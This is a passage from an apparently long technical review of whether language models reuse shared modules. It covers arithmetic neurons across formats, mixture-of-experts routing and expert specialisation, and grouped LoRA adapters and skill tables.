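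For each format, the researchers identified the most important 1% of neurons. Overlap with the neurons for digits was highest for English (0.145), followed by Spanish (0.078) and Italian (0.069), the same order as accuracy. The overlap expected by chance was about 0.005. Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58). The correlation for Italian was not statistically significant, and all three correlations are based on only 13 models.

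The pattern also held for individual problems. The answer was almost always wrong when the digit neurons contributed little to it, and a larger contribution meant a right answer was more likely, but still far from certain. But in Llama-3.1-8B, neurons selected using only the digit problems that the model got wrong did not predict which word problems it would get right.

A patching experiment tested the effect of these neurons directly. For example, the researchers might give the digit neurons their activity from "forty-four plus twenty-two" while the model reads "forty-four minus twenty-two". If those neurons help with the calculation, the model's preference should shift from the subtraction answer towards the addition answer. The shift tended to be larger on problems the model had solved correctly. This correlation between shift size and correctness was positive in 35 of 38 combinations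 of model and format and significant in 32, and it was much weaker for random neurons.

This is strong level 2 evidence, because neurons found with one format affect answers in another. It does not reach level 3, because the same neurons could help represent the numbers or select the answer while other parts of the model do the addition. The paper acknowledges that its circuits do not show which algorithm the neurons carry out. An overlap of 0.145 is also low enough that each format could rely on many separate components.

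### Tests of a common operation

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* studies how three Llama models do arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems. Ablating the neurons common to all three formats quickly damaged performance in every format, whereas ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect. The paper also tested the reverse, keeping the shared neurons and replacing the other neurons in the later layers with their average activity. In Llama-3-8B, keeping 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer preserved nearly all of the model's performance on addition and subtraction, although the early layers and attention heads remained intact.

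The researchers then looked for problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt into the failed one. Copying the activity of about 50 neurons per layer from code or word problems into symbols corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction. It corrected 80 to 85% of failures in multiplication, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. The paper concludes that most failures come from the wrong activity in a common circuit rather than from using a different circuit.

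A simpler explanation for part of this result is that the copied activity may have supplied a finished answer instead of repairing the calculation. The two problems had the same answer, and the model had already found it in the successful attempt. The researchers copied activity at the final token from layer 16 onwards, and by layer 19 they could usually read the answer from Llama-3-8B's internal state. The experiment shows that the formats use a common internal code for results, but not that they use the same circuit for addition.

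The paper also classifies what each shared neuron responds to, such as results in a certain range or with a certain final digit. The classifications agree well across the three formats, with an average three-way overlap of 0.64, although only 30.6% of neurons have exactly the same labels in all three. This suggests many of the neurons play similar roles in each format, at least if the models add by combining many such narrow rules.

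In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, and found an example of a rule of this kind. According to a review of the paper, one feature responds to a number ending in 6 together with a number ending in 9, and favours results ending in 5. It is active when the model calculates 36+59, works out the year of a citation, or fills in a value in a spreadsheet. Activity in several contexts is only level 1 evidence by itself. But a general number detector would not respond to such a specific combination, so the feature probably performs the same step of addition in all three contexts.

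The clearest level 3 evidence in arithmetic is the experiment by Feucht and colleagues, who moved the result of a sum into a question about months. The model had to convert the imported number into a month, so this transfer could not succeed by supplying a finished answer, as the transfers between symbols, code and word problems could. Along with the link between inhibition and mover heads in GPT-2 Medium, the experiment shows that a language model can use the same operation in tasks with different answers. The tasks in both cases could have appeared in some form in the training data, so neither result shows that the operation works in a task that is new to the model.

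## What do the experts in mixture-of-experts models specialise in?

Experts in mixture-of-experts language models respond to different kinds of text, and some appear to have narrow functions, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. But researchers have not yet shown that any one expert performs the same operation in unrelated tasks.

In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through every neuron in an MLP block, and researchers have to search for modules. An MoE model has its neurons already divided into experts, and it learns where to send each token. One expert could therefore learn addition and be used in every task that needs it. But Béna and Goodman found that dividing a network structurally does not by itself make its parts specialise.

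### How the layer works

In an MoE layer, many parallel MLPs, the experts, take the place of a single MLP block. For each token, a router multiplies the token's internal state, h, by a matrix of learned weights, P, to give every expert a score:

g = Ph.

The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores. It converts their scores into positive weights that add up to 1, usually with a function called softmax, and uses the weights to combine the experts' outputs:

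sᵢ = exp(gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ)

y = Σᵢ sᵢEᵢ(h).

Here Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i, and both sums cover only the selected experts. The layer then adds y to the residual stream.

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two per token, and that a token's internal state is h = (1, 2).

| Expert | Router weights | Score | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.73 | (2, 0) |
| B | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.27 | (0, 4) |
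| C | (2, −1) | 0 | none | not computed |
| D | (1, −1) | −1 | none | not computed |

The layer's output is 0.73 × (2, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 4) = (1.46, 1.08). The layer does not run experts C and D for this token. Developers use MoE layers mainly because skipping experts reduces computation. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in each layer but runs only eight of them for each token.

Some models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router. If our layer had one that output (1, 1), the total would be (2.46, 2.08). Developers hope that shared experts will learn common skills, such as general syntax, and leave the routed experts free to specialise.

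Mixture-of-experts models date from 1991, when Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed "adaptive mixtures of local experts". *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026) explains that the router in these early models tended to send similar inputs to the same expert.

### Keeping every expert busy

A router can easily come to rely on a few experts. An expert that receives more tokens learns faster, which gives the router more reason to choose it. Developers usually counter this with a load-balancing loss. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, analyse a simple version:

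L = Σᵢ (p̄ᵢ − 1/E)².

E is the number of experts, and p̄ᵢ is the probability the router assigns to expert i, averaged over a batch of tokens. With four experts and averages of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the loss is 0.45² + 3 × 0.15² = 0.27. The loss is zero when all four averages are 0.25.

The load-balancing loss depends on averages over a batch, so the router can still strongly favour particular experts for individual tokens. If half of a batch is about law and half about mathematics, the router can send law to experts A and B and mathematics to C and D without penalty. But if the whole batch is about law, the same division leaves C and D idle, and the loss penalises it. This may explain why, in an earlier finding that Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick discuss, models that balanced their experts over small batches showed no specialisation by topic.

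Balancing could also work against reuse. If many tasks needed the same adder, the expert that contained it would attract more than its share of tokens, and the loss would push the router to send some of them elsewhere. Other experts might then learn to add as well. (Some models balance their experts without an extra loss, and methods such as EMO deliberately train experts to form groups.)

### Early evidence for words and for subjects

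The first analyses of large MoE language models reached different conclusions. In 2024, "Mixtral of Experts" reported little sign that experts specialised by subject in Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer. Routing seemed to follow syntax and the identity of individual tokens. "OLMoE: Open Mixture-of-Experts Language Models" reported that in OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer, some experts were used much more often for particular kinds of text.

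The models themselves may have differed. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that Mixtral's developers started its experts as copies of a trained MLP block, which would have made the experts more alike.

Both analyses also relied on counts of how often the router chose each expert in different collections of documents. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *SAE Interprets MoE* that the router chooses experts for each token, whereas the labels describe whole documents. A mathematics problem about two trains contains many tokens that have nothing to do with mathematics. The router can also select an expert that contributes very little to the layer's output.

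### The standing committee

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that a few experts dominate in every subject. They gave three models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, which they sorted into nine domains. For each domain and layer, they averaged the router's weights and listed the top k experts, where k is the number the model normally runs per token. They then calculated the Jaccard overlap between the domains' lists.

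| Model | Routed experts per layer | Experts used per token (k) | Mean overlap | Lowest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.53 |

A mean overlap of 0.87 implies that the lists of eight experts for two domains typically differed by one expert or none, since two lists with seven experts in common overlap by 7/9, or 0.78. Two random lists of eight from 64 would share only one expert on average. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's overlap was just as high, even though it has two shared experts that should already handle the common work.

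The researchers then looked for experts that ranked highly and consistently across domains. In each layer, they found a "standing committee" of one to five experts that together received 14% to 71% of the total routing weight.

However, by default the researchers recorded routing only at the last token of each input. MMLU prompts often end the same way, for example with "Answer:". If theirs did, they were comparing the same token in every domain, just as the model was about to choose between A, B, C and D. The overlap might then reflect the exam format more than the subjects. The paper does not give the wording of its prompts, so this is only a possibility.

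A second experiment used 1,000 passages of web text in ten languages, which probably did not all end with the same token. The researchers tested only DeepSeek-V2-Lite and compared four groups of languages instead of subjects. They again found small committees, of one to four experts, which received 12% to 66% of the routing weight. Routing can therefore concentrate on a few experts without a multiple-choice format. But the researchers did not report how much the top experts overlapped between language groups, so there is no web-text figure to compare with the 0.87.

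The committees for the two kinds of text also had mostly different members. The paper lists both committees for 14 layers. They shared one expert in eight of these layers and none in the other six. Random committees of the same sizes would share about one expert in total across the 14 layers, so a few experts probably serve both kinds of text. But most of a committee's membership depended on the input. Membership also depended on k. When the researchers reduced k from eight to six in OLMoE, only 39% of the original members remained.

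Wang, Xu and colleagues tested whether committees matter by blocking them in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. Blocking the committee in layer 2 cut accuracy on MMLU from 39% to 12%. Accuracy fell to 9% when they blocked only the one in layer 10, and to 3% when they blocked only the one in layer 26. The committee listed for layer 10 had one member, expert 60, which was also the only committee member in that layer for web text.

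This is limited evidence for one important, widely used expert because, as the researchers acknowledge, they did not compare blocking the committee with blocking other equally busy experts. The accuracy is also suspiciously low. A model that had lost its knowledge but could still guess would be right about 25% of the time. After the intervention, the model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions, and its other answers were right less often than guesses would be. Blocking the committee probably disrupted the model's ability to answer in the required form, though it may have had other effects too.

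### Similar states go to similar experts

The router's simple formula explains part of this pattern. Because the scores are Ph, a small change in h can only cause a limited change in the scores. If our token's state were (1.1, 2) instead of (1, 2), the scores would be 2, 1.1, 0.2 and −0.9, and the router would still choose A and B. In general,

‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖P‖ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖,

where ‖P‖ is the most that the router can stretch any difference between two states. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a tighter version, which takes account of the directions in which real states vary, and confirm the pattern in five models. Two texts about the same subject may use the same experts simply because the model represents them similarly.

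But two tokens can also use the same experts when the model represents them quite differently. For example, a state of (2, 4) is far from (1, 2), but its scores are 4, 2, 0 and −2, so the router again chooses A and B.

In the same analysis, load balancing reduces the effect on routing of information that all tokens share. Suppose that each state is a common part μ plus an individual part ξ, so the scores are Pμ + Pξ. If Pμ gives some experts higher scores, it does so for every token, which upsets the balance. Minimising the load-balancing loss therefore pushes the entries of Pμ towards being equal. Once they are equal, Pμ adds the same number to every score, which changes neither the ranking nor the weights, so the common part no longer affects routing. In practice the model also has to predict text well, so the common part can still have some effect. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that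 standing committees reflect this kind of common information, such as similar syntax.

Their experiments show that routing at the end of a prompt can be a poor guide to how a model will use its experts afterwards. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used almost identical experts while the model was reading them. Once the model began to answer the question, its choice of experts diverged from its choice for the passage, and experts that had seemed unnecessary for reading became important for predicting the answer. A model without the same structured reasoning format did not show a comparable overlap.

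Similar content does not guarantee similar routing either. The researchers ran solutions to 30 competition problems, written by 60 models, through three MoE models. Solutions to the same problem by different models had an expert overlap of about 60%, roughly the same as solutions to different problems by one model. Style apparently affected routing about as much as the mathematical problem did.

Experts could still have distinct functions, because the geometric account describes only how tokens reach an expert, not what the expert does with them. For example, if the model gave all additions similar internal states, a linear router could send them all to one expert that performs addition.

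### Experts with narrow jobs

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, examine the experts' own activity and outputs. They began with individual neurons in 12 models, some with MoE layers and some with ordinary MLP blocks. For each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or an element of computer code, they trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from the activity of one to 64 neurons. If one neuron is enough, that neuron tracks the concept closely, but if the classifier needs dozens, the information is spread across them.

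Classifiers did better with a single neuron from an MoE expert than with one from an ordinary MLP block, and the gap narrowed as they used more neurons. OLMoE beat an ordinary model from the same family that uses about seven times as many weights for each token. Models that used a smaller fraction of their experts per token tended to have clearer neurons.

However, the comparison probably favours MoE models. The researchers reported the best layer and expert for each concept, and OLMoE has 1,024 experts to choose from, whereas an ordinary model has one MLP block per layer. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent it, so the router had already done some of the sorting.

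They next asked a language model to describe hundreds of whole experts from the passages in which each expert contributed most to the residual stream. Another run of the model then used each description to distinguish new passages that activated the expert from passages that activated other experts. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform narrow tasks, rather than specialising in a broad subject or simply detecting particular tokens. One OLMoE expert, for example, promotes closing brackets inside LaTeX formulas, another continues the endings of chemical names, and a third deals with the rules of role-playing games. In a different model, an expert responds to words such as "and" and promotes likely continuations. These descriptions come from each expert's strongest examples, so they may miss what it does the rest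 of the time.

The researchers tested 30 OLMoE experts more directly, with 20 new sentences for each. Each sentence contained a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word that it should promote. In "the elephant in the room", for example, the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". The researchers ranked all 64 experts in the layer by how much each one's output directly raised the target word's score. The expected expert usually ranked first or at least in the top eight.

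OLMoE runs only eight experts per token and the other 56 contribute zero, so any selected expert that helped the target word at all would rank in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time. This is close to the 87.5% that random selection would give, as we would expect for sentences with no particular connection to the expert. The test shows that the descriptions predict when an expert will be active and often what it will promote. Herbst and colleagues call this causal evidence, but they did not remove any experts in this test, so it doesn't show that the model needs them.

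They also grouped the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters, and measured how far each expert's preferred words differed from the average for its layer. The difference was largest with 5,000 clusters, which they interpret as evidence that experts have narrow jobs. But dividing the same words more finely almost always makes two distributions look more different, so this evidence is weaker than it seems.

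### Java, geometry and arithmetic

Zhuo and colleagues used the model's own features to define the categories. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's output as a combination of a few features from a very large set. The set had about a million features for each of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Because an MoE layer adds up its experts' outputs, we can divide each feature's activity exactly between the experts, apart from a constant. In the four-expert example, if a feature measures the sum of the two output numbers, its activity is 1.46 + 1.08 = 2.54. Expert A supplies 58% of this activity and expert B supplies 42%.

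In layer 30, the expert that contributed most to a feature supplied 51% of its activity on average, although the largest router weight averaged 23%. More than half of the features in each layer had exactly one dominant expert, meaning one that typically supplied at least a fifth of the feature's activity. The researchers used a language model to describe a sample of the features that each expert dominated, and then to judge how many belonged to a given theme.

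| Expert in layer 30 | Theme | Share of its own features | Share of other experts' features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

These experts specialise in parts of programming and mathematics, so counting only "code" and "maths" would miss the differences between them. Not every expert has one theme; Expert 72, for example, covers both algorithms and physical fitness. *RouterInterp* (2026) likewise finds that no single concept captures an expert's behaviour, although a combination of features can make its routing understandable.

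A specialised expert does not necessarily handle most of its subject. The layer has 127 other experts, so even if only a small share of each one's features concern that subject, they can together outnumber the specialist's. If every expert contributed equally to the sample, expert 50 would have about a quarter of the Java features, and expert 76 only about 6% of those for arithmetic and polynomials. Some of the remaining features may be misclassified, but nothing in the table suggests that the layer's arithmetic is concentrated in one expert.

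The features also describe contexts more than operations. Expert 76, for example, has a feature labelled "Polynomial long division", which might be active because the expert is dividing polynomials or because the text is about dividing them. Zhuo and colleagues did not remove any experts. They predict the effects of doing so and leave the prediction for others to test.

### What happens when researchers change an expert

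Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, intervened on single experts in a small model with eight layers of 1,024 experts. Each expert reads one direction in the internal state and writes along another, so it is closer to a neuron than to the experts in a large model.

Blocking one expert associated with words about time reduced the probability of such words by 33.7% on relevant prompts. Blocking one associated with places reduced the probability of place words by 23.2%. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control because the model uses only a handful of the 1,024 experts at a time, so a random one would rarely have been active. Blocking experts for numbers and for connecting words such as "moreover" also had almost no effect, because the router seldom selected them on the test prompts.

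A different intervention gives better evidence. Replacing the direction that the place expert writes reduced the probability of place words by 45.8% on relevant prompts and changed nothing on control prompts, so the expert does promote words for places. But an expert this small could not contain a multi-step procedure such as addition.

In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) adjusted the router's scores for selected groups of experts in larger models. "Domain experts" were those that the router chose often and confidently for a task, and "driver experts" were those whose scores most affected the model's predictions. When the researchers multiplied the domain experts' scores by a number below one, such as 0.8, Mixtral's accuracy at recognising emotions in dialogue fell from 51.4% to 43.1%. Doing the same to driver experts lowered it to 44.1%. The task evidently depends on these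 experts, but evidence that they specialise in it would also require performance on other tasks to hold up under the same change.

### Different units, different answers

Much of the apparent conflict between studies comes from measuring different things, and their findings could all be correct. For example, an expert might close brackets in formulas, computer code and citations. Comparing domains would show the same expert active in all three, which suggests a generalist. Examining tokens would show that it responds to punctuation, and examining its outputs would show that it performs a narrow operation.

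An expert can also do different work in different domains, because it contains many neurons. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output, taking the router's weights into account. In six models, they selected the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most for each kind of text. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%. Random sets would share 6.25%.

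Most experts served several domains, but unevenly. For each domain, between 13% and 23% of the experts held an unusually large share of the neurons selected only for that domain. Together, these experts contained 66–83% of those neurons, and the router tended to favour them for text from that domain. This pattern resembles Li and Subramani's finding in ordinary transformers, where tasks used the same large MLP blocks but mostly different neurons.

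Both this study and the one on standing committees tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose domains seem to share experts much more than neurons. Some of the difference could arise because Zhou and colleagues measured activity across whole passages, whereas Wang, Xu and colleagues mainly looked at the last token. The exam format may matter too. When Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with free writing in the same domain, only 35% of the top neurons matched on average, compared with over 60% for two samples in the same format.

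The claim that experts do not specialise at all is harder to reconcile with this evidence. A standing committee of experts can handle common work while other experts specialise, and Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that these others hold knowledge about particular domains. Their results count against the idea that each subject has its own separate set of experts, but not against narrower specialisation.

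### Has any expert become a reusable procedure?

The committees provide the best evidence that unrelated subjects use the same experts, but what the committees do is uncertain. Wang, Xu and colleagues propose that they organise reasoning and syntax, based on level 1 evidence that words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" repeatedly activate them in several domains. The blocking experiment points towards level 2, but it lacks the necessary control and does not identify an operation that the committees perform.

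The experts that Herbst and colleagues describe have the opposite problem, because their operations are recognisable but have not been shown to serve several tasks. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, but the researchers did not test whether it also does so in computer code or ordinary prose. Another follows "and" with a likely continuation. It probably works in texts on many subjects, but predicting text after "and" is a single task.

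Several experts could also have learned the same procedure, as Kumar and colleagues feared. *MoE Lens* (2026) reports that the output of a single expert is enough to approximate a model's next-token prediction. This might be because the other experts are partly redundant, or because the residual stream already contains most of the information for the prediction. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the two experts in most pairs dominate almost entirely different features, which is evidence against exact copies. But two experts could add numbers in the same way and represent the results with different features, as the separate adders in Csordás and colleagues' study might have done.

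Expert 76 in layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B would be a good candidate for a direct test. Researchers could block it while the model adds plain numbers, solves a word problem and works out a date, then see whether performance falls more than when they block other experts that are equally active on the same tokens. If performance fell on all three tasks, they could then repeat Feucht and colleagues' transfer test with the expert's output, copying it from a sum into a question about dates. To look for duplicates, they could send tokens that would normally go to expert 76 to another expert that handles arithmetic and check whether the answers remain correct.

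## Can modules be formed by grouping similar tasks or documents?

Training similar documents or tasks together can produce parts that work on their own, but these usually correspond to a subject or a kind of task rather than to a single procedure. Researchers have used two main approaches. In one, they group documents while training a mixture-of-experts model to predict text. In the other, they start with a trained model, train a small set of extra weights for each task, and then group or combine these sets.

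### One pool of experts per document

Experts in standard MoE models often respond to kinds of words that occur in every subject, so a text about medicine uses experts from all over the model. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) changed the training so that all the tokens in a document must choose from one limited pool of experts. A document usually keeps to one subject, so they expected documents about similar subjects to end up with similar pools without anyone labeling the subjects.

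As usual, the router gives each token t a probability pₜ(i) of using expert i. The training algorithm then averages these probabilities over the T tokens in the document,

p̄ᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ pₜ(i),

and puts the d experts with the highest averages in the pool. Each token uses its k most probable experts from that pool.

Suppose a document has three tokens, the layer has four experts, the pool holds two and each token uses one.

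| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Token 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Token 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The pool consists of A and B. The first two tokens use A, as they would have anyway. The third would have used D but has to use B, so B learns from it instead.

The pool size varies randomly from document to document, because a model trained with a single pool size works well only at that size. In a smaller test, a model trained with pools of 32 scored 36.6% on MMLU when it could use 32 experts per layer, but only 33.6% when it could use all of them. A model trained with pools of varying size scored 37.0% with 32 experts per layer and 38.1% with all of them.

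Balancing load over only a few documents at a time works against the pools, so Wang, Bhagia and Min counted expert use over a much larger batch. This also made training more stable.

### What a quarter of the experts can do

The full-size EMO model has 14 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion per token. Each layer has 128 experts, including one shared expert. The researchers trained it and a standard model of the same design on the same 1 trillion tokens. For each subject in MMLU and a harder version of the exam, they ranked the experts by average routing probability on sample questions, kept the top ones and deleted the rest.

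EMO lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy with 25% of its experts and about 3 points with 12.5%. The standard model lost about 10 and 15 points with the same cuts. Both full models score about 42% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so a loss of 15 points would leave the standard model little better than guessing. The choice of experts also mattered, since accuracy fell quickly towards chance when the researchers kept random ones.

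Wang, Bhagia and Min also clustered training tokens by how they were routed, and a language model labeled the clusters. EMO's clusters matched topics such as health, US politics, and film and music reviews, while the standard model's matched categories such as prepositions and definite articles. A separate comparison of 24 subject areas showed the same contrast, mainly in the later layers. In the early layers, neither model separated the subjects much.

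The separation slightly lowers performance on some benchmarks when the whole model is in use. EMO scored 57.9 on five text-generation benchmarks, compared with 59.7 for the standard model. It solved 12.0% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 13.9%. On MMLU it scored slightly higher, with 42.8% compared with 42.4%. The researchers describe the two models as matching, which is fair for most of the benchmarks, but the gap on GSM8K is about a seventh of the standard model's score.

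Small groups of experts also did badly on MMLU's "other" category, a collection of leftover subjects, where smaller models trained from scratch beat them. The researchers left this category out of their averages. They see the failure as evidence that EMO's abilities are localised. This is plausible, because a mixed set of questions would need experts from many groups.

EMO's structure depends partly on using pools from the start of training. When the researchers added pools to the standard model only for a final 50 billion tokens, it scored 42.3% on MMLU with all its experts and 38.8% with a quarter of them. That drop is smaller than without pools, but EMO scored higher with a quarter of its experts, at 41.4%.

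If a group of experts were a fully separate module, we could remove it, improve it and put it back without losing any of the improvement. Wang, Bhagia and Min removed a group of 32 experts, trained it further and reinserted it. The full model then did better than before, but not as well as the retrained group did alone. This may be because the full model's router sends some tokens to experts outside the group, which have not had the extra training.

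These experiments compare subjects rather than operations, so they do not show whether EMO learns a common procedure once. For example, physics papers and recipes both need addition. They could use the same adding expert, since their pools can overlap, or the shared expert could do the adding. But EMO selects each pool using an average over the whole document. If a recipe contains only one sum, an expert that only adds would have a low average and could be left out of the pool. The experts for recipes might then have to learn addition separately. Grouping by document could therefore lead experts to duplicate procedures that many subjects need only occasionally.

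### Subjects that people choose

Other systems rely on people to divide the data. Branch-Train-MiX (2024) trains separate copies of a language model on different subjects and then combines them into a mixture of experts. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) point out in *FlexOlmo* that such methods then need further training on all the data together, which is impossible if the owners cannot share it.

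FlexOlmo avoids that step. Each data owner starts with the same public model and builds a two-expert version of it. One expert is the public model's MLP block, which stays frozen along with the attention layers, and the other is a copy of that block trained on the owner's private data. When Shi, Bhagia and colleagues trained the copies without the frozen expert, the copies drifted too far apart to combine well.

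Each owner also trains one row of the router, and that row starts as an average representation of the owner's documents. The developers combine the experts by stacking the rows. Because each private expert was trained alongside only the public one, they also subtract a constant from each private expert's score to keep it from receiving too many tokens when there are several private experts.

The researchers tested this with seven kinds of text, including news, code, mathematics and posts from Reddit. On average over 31 tasks, the combined model improved on the public model by 41% in relative terms and did 10.1% better than models merged by earlier methods. It improved even on some benchmarks where no single private dataset had helped.

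In FlexOlmo, experts can share procedures only through the public model. If the experts for mathematics and code both need a procedure that the public model lacks, each must learn its own copy, because no trainable weight is trained on both datasets. The combined model may still be very useful, and an owner can withdraw an expert at any time, but the modules are separate by design.

Wang, Bhagia and Min object that fixed subjects restrict what a model can learn and that labels are hard to obtain for a whole training set. ModuleFormer (2023), an earlier method, needs no labels and instead rewards a strong statistical link between tokens and experts. In their attempt to reproduce it, Wang, Bhagia and Min found that it did no better than a standard MoE model and that its performance fell sharply once fewer than 40% of the experts remained. They propose a rival method, which could bias their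 test, but they report that ModuleFormer's original results show the same weakness.

### Groups inside an ordinary model

An ordinary model may already contain useful groups that researchers only need to find. Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023), in *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, divided existing MLP blocks into experts without adding weights. They call the result EMoE, which is unrelated to EMO. They grouped neurons with similar incoming weights, because such neurons tend to be active together. A group's routing score is the average input to its neurons, and the model uses only the highest-scoring groups.

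The groups differed between tasks, though not completely. One expert was often active in all eight language tasks, while another was very active in two and hardly active in two others. This is level 1 evidence, and the method groups neurons by what activates them, which may not match how they affect the output.

Fine-tuning the divided models gave slightly better results than ordinary fine-tuning, raising the average over the eight tasks from 84.35 to 85.09 for BERT-Large and from 84.61 to 85.45 for GPT2-XL. To find out why, Qiu and colleagues divided a model only during fine-tuning and then restored the original blocks, which kept almost the whole gain, whereas dividing a model only after ordinary fine-tuning did not help on average. The division therefore improved learning, apparently by blocking neurons that would have interfered with the new task, but these results do not show that the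 finished model works better as a set of separate modules.

### One adapter for each group of tasks

The second route starts with adapters, which are small sets of trained weights added to a frozen model. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. If a layer of the model multiplies its input x by a matrix W, LoRA changes the result to

h = Wx + sBAx.

Training leaves W fixed and changes only A and B. A has r rows and B has r columns, where r, the rank, is a small number such as 4, and s is a scaling factor. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights, while A and B together contain 8,000 at rank 4. A measures the input along r directions, and B turns each measurement into a change in the output.

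*Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs* (Ostapenko, Su and colleagues, 2024) examines how best to divide 256 language tasks among adapters. Tasks cannot help one another if each has its own adapter, but they may interfere if they all share one, so the researchers looked for groups of tasks that could share an adapter.

They first trained adapters on pairs of tasks, both separately and together. To compare two adapters, they put all the weights in each adapter's A and B into a single list and took the cosine between the two lists. The more similar the separately trained adapters were, the more the two tasks tended to benefit from joint training.

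They then used this similarity to build a library in four steps:

1. Train an adapter briefly on each of the 256 tasks.
2. Compare the adapters' weights and sort the tasks into ten groups.
3. Discard the first adapters and train a new one on all the data in each group.
4. For a new input, either average the ten adapters or route each token to the most relevant ones.

The routing method, Arrow, needs no further training. For each adapter, it finds the direction in the model's internal state that the adapter amplifies most. It then sends a token to the adapters whose directions align best with the token's state.

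The table gives the average accuracy on ten tasks that the researchers had kept out of training, for two base models.

| Adapters | Use on a new task | Phi-2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Base model | 63.8% | 59.5% |
| One for all tasks | Always active | 65.5% | 63.1% |
| One per task (256) | Average | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| One per task (256) | Arrow | 66.6% | 64.4% |
| One per group (10) | Average | 67.1% | 64.6% |
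| One per group (10) | Arrow | 67.4% | 63.9% |

When the model averaged its adapters, groups of tasks did better than either extreme, but much of this gain did not depend on the tasks in a group being similar. Phi-2 still scored 66.4% when the researchers assigned tasks to ten groups at random. Random grouping gave more than half of the improvement over a single adapter, and grouping similar tasks added another 0.7 points. Keeping each task's examples together did help, since spreading them over all ten groups lowered the score to 64.8%.

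The results were similar when the researchers trained further on 12 other new tasks. With all the training data, similar groups scored 78.8, random groups scored 76.7, and starting without a library scored 75.5. With a tenth of the data, the scores were 68.2, 67.6 and 53.9. A library therefore helped most when data were scarce, but then it hardly mattered how the researchers had grouped the tasks.

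Routing among the ten group adapters instead of averaging them made little difference, raising the score by 0.3 points for Phi-2 and lowering it by 0.7 for Mistral. Averaging produces one fixed change to the weights, which the model applies to every input, so the best results for Mistral came from a system that was modular during training but not in use. Routing helped more with 256 adapters, probably because most of them were irrelevant to any given input.

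### Learning which tasks share a skill

Ostapenko and colleagues put each task in exactly one group, but a task might need several procedures. *Polytropon*, the system that Ponti, Sordoni and colleagues (2022) describe in *Combining Modular Skills in Multitask Learning*, learns a table with a row for each task and a column for each skill. An entry zᵢⱼ is 1 if task i uses skill j and 0 if it does not. The weights for task i are

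θᵢ = θ₀ + Σⱼ zᵢⱼφⱼ / Σⱼ zᵢⱼ,

where θ₀ is the set of weights that all tasks use and φⱼ is the set of changes for skill j.

In the example of one adder, the sum task would have the row (1, 0) and the product task (1, 1), because both use the first skill and only the product task uses the second. The table can also represent no sharing, where each task uses a different skill, and complete sharing, where all tasks use a single skill.

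Gradient descent cannot adjust entries that jump between 0 and 1, so during training each entry is a random value in between, and the model learns how likely it is to be near 1. The table can also collapse, with every task using every skill. To prevent this, Ponti and colleagues tried a penalty that favours a sparse table but makes tasks more likely to reuse skills that many others already use. They also tried giving the table a higher learning rate than the skills.

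On eight levels of a grid world in which an agent follows English instructions, Polytropon needed fewer attempts to reach a 99% success rate than a fully shared network or a separate network for each level. It also outperformed a version whose table the researchers had filled in with the skills that the game's designers used to create each level, so the designers' division into skills was not the best one for learning. On a collection of 160 language tasks, Polytropon also adapted better to new tasks from a few examples.

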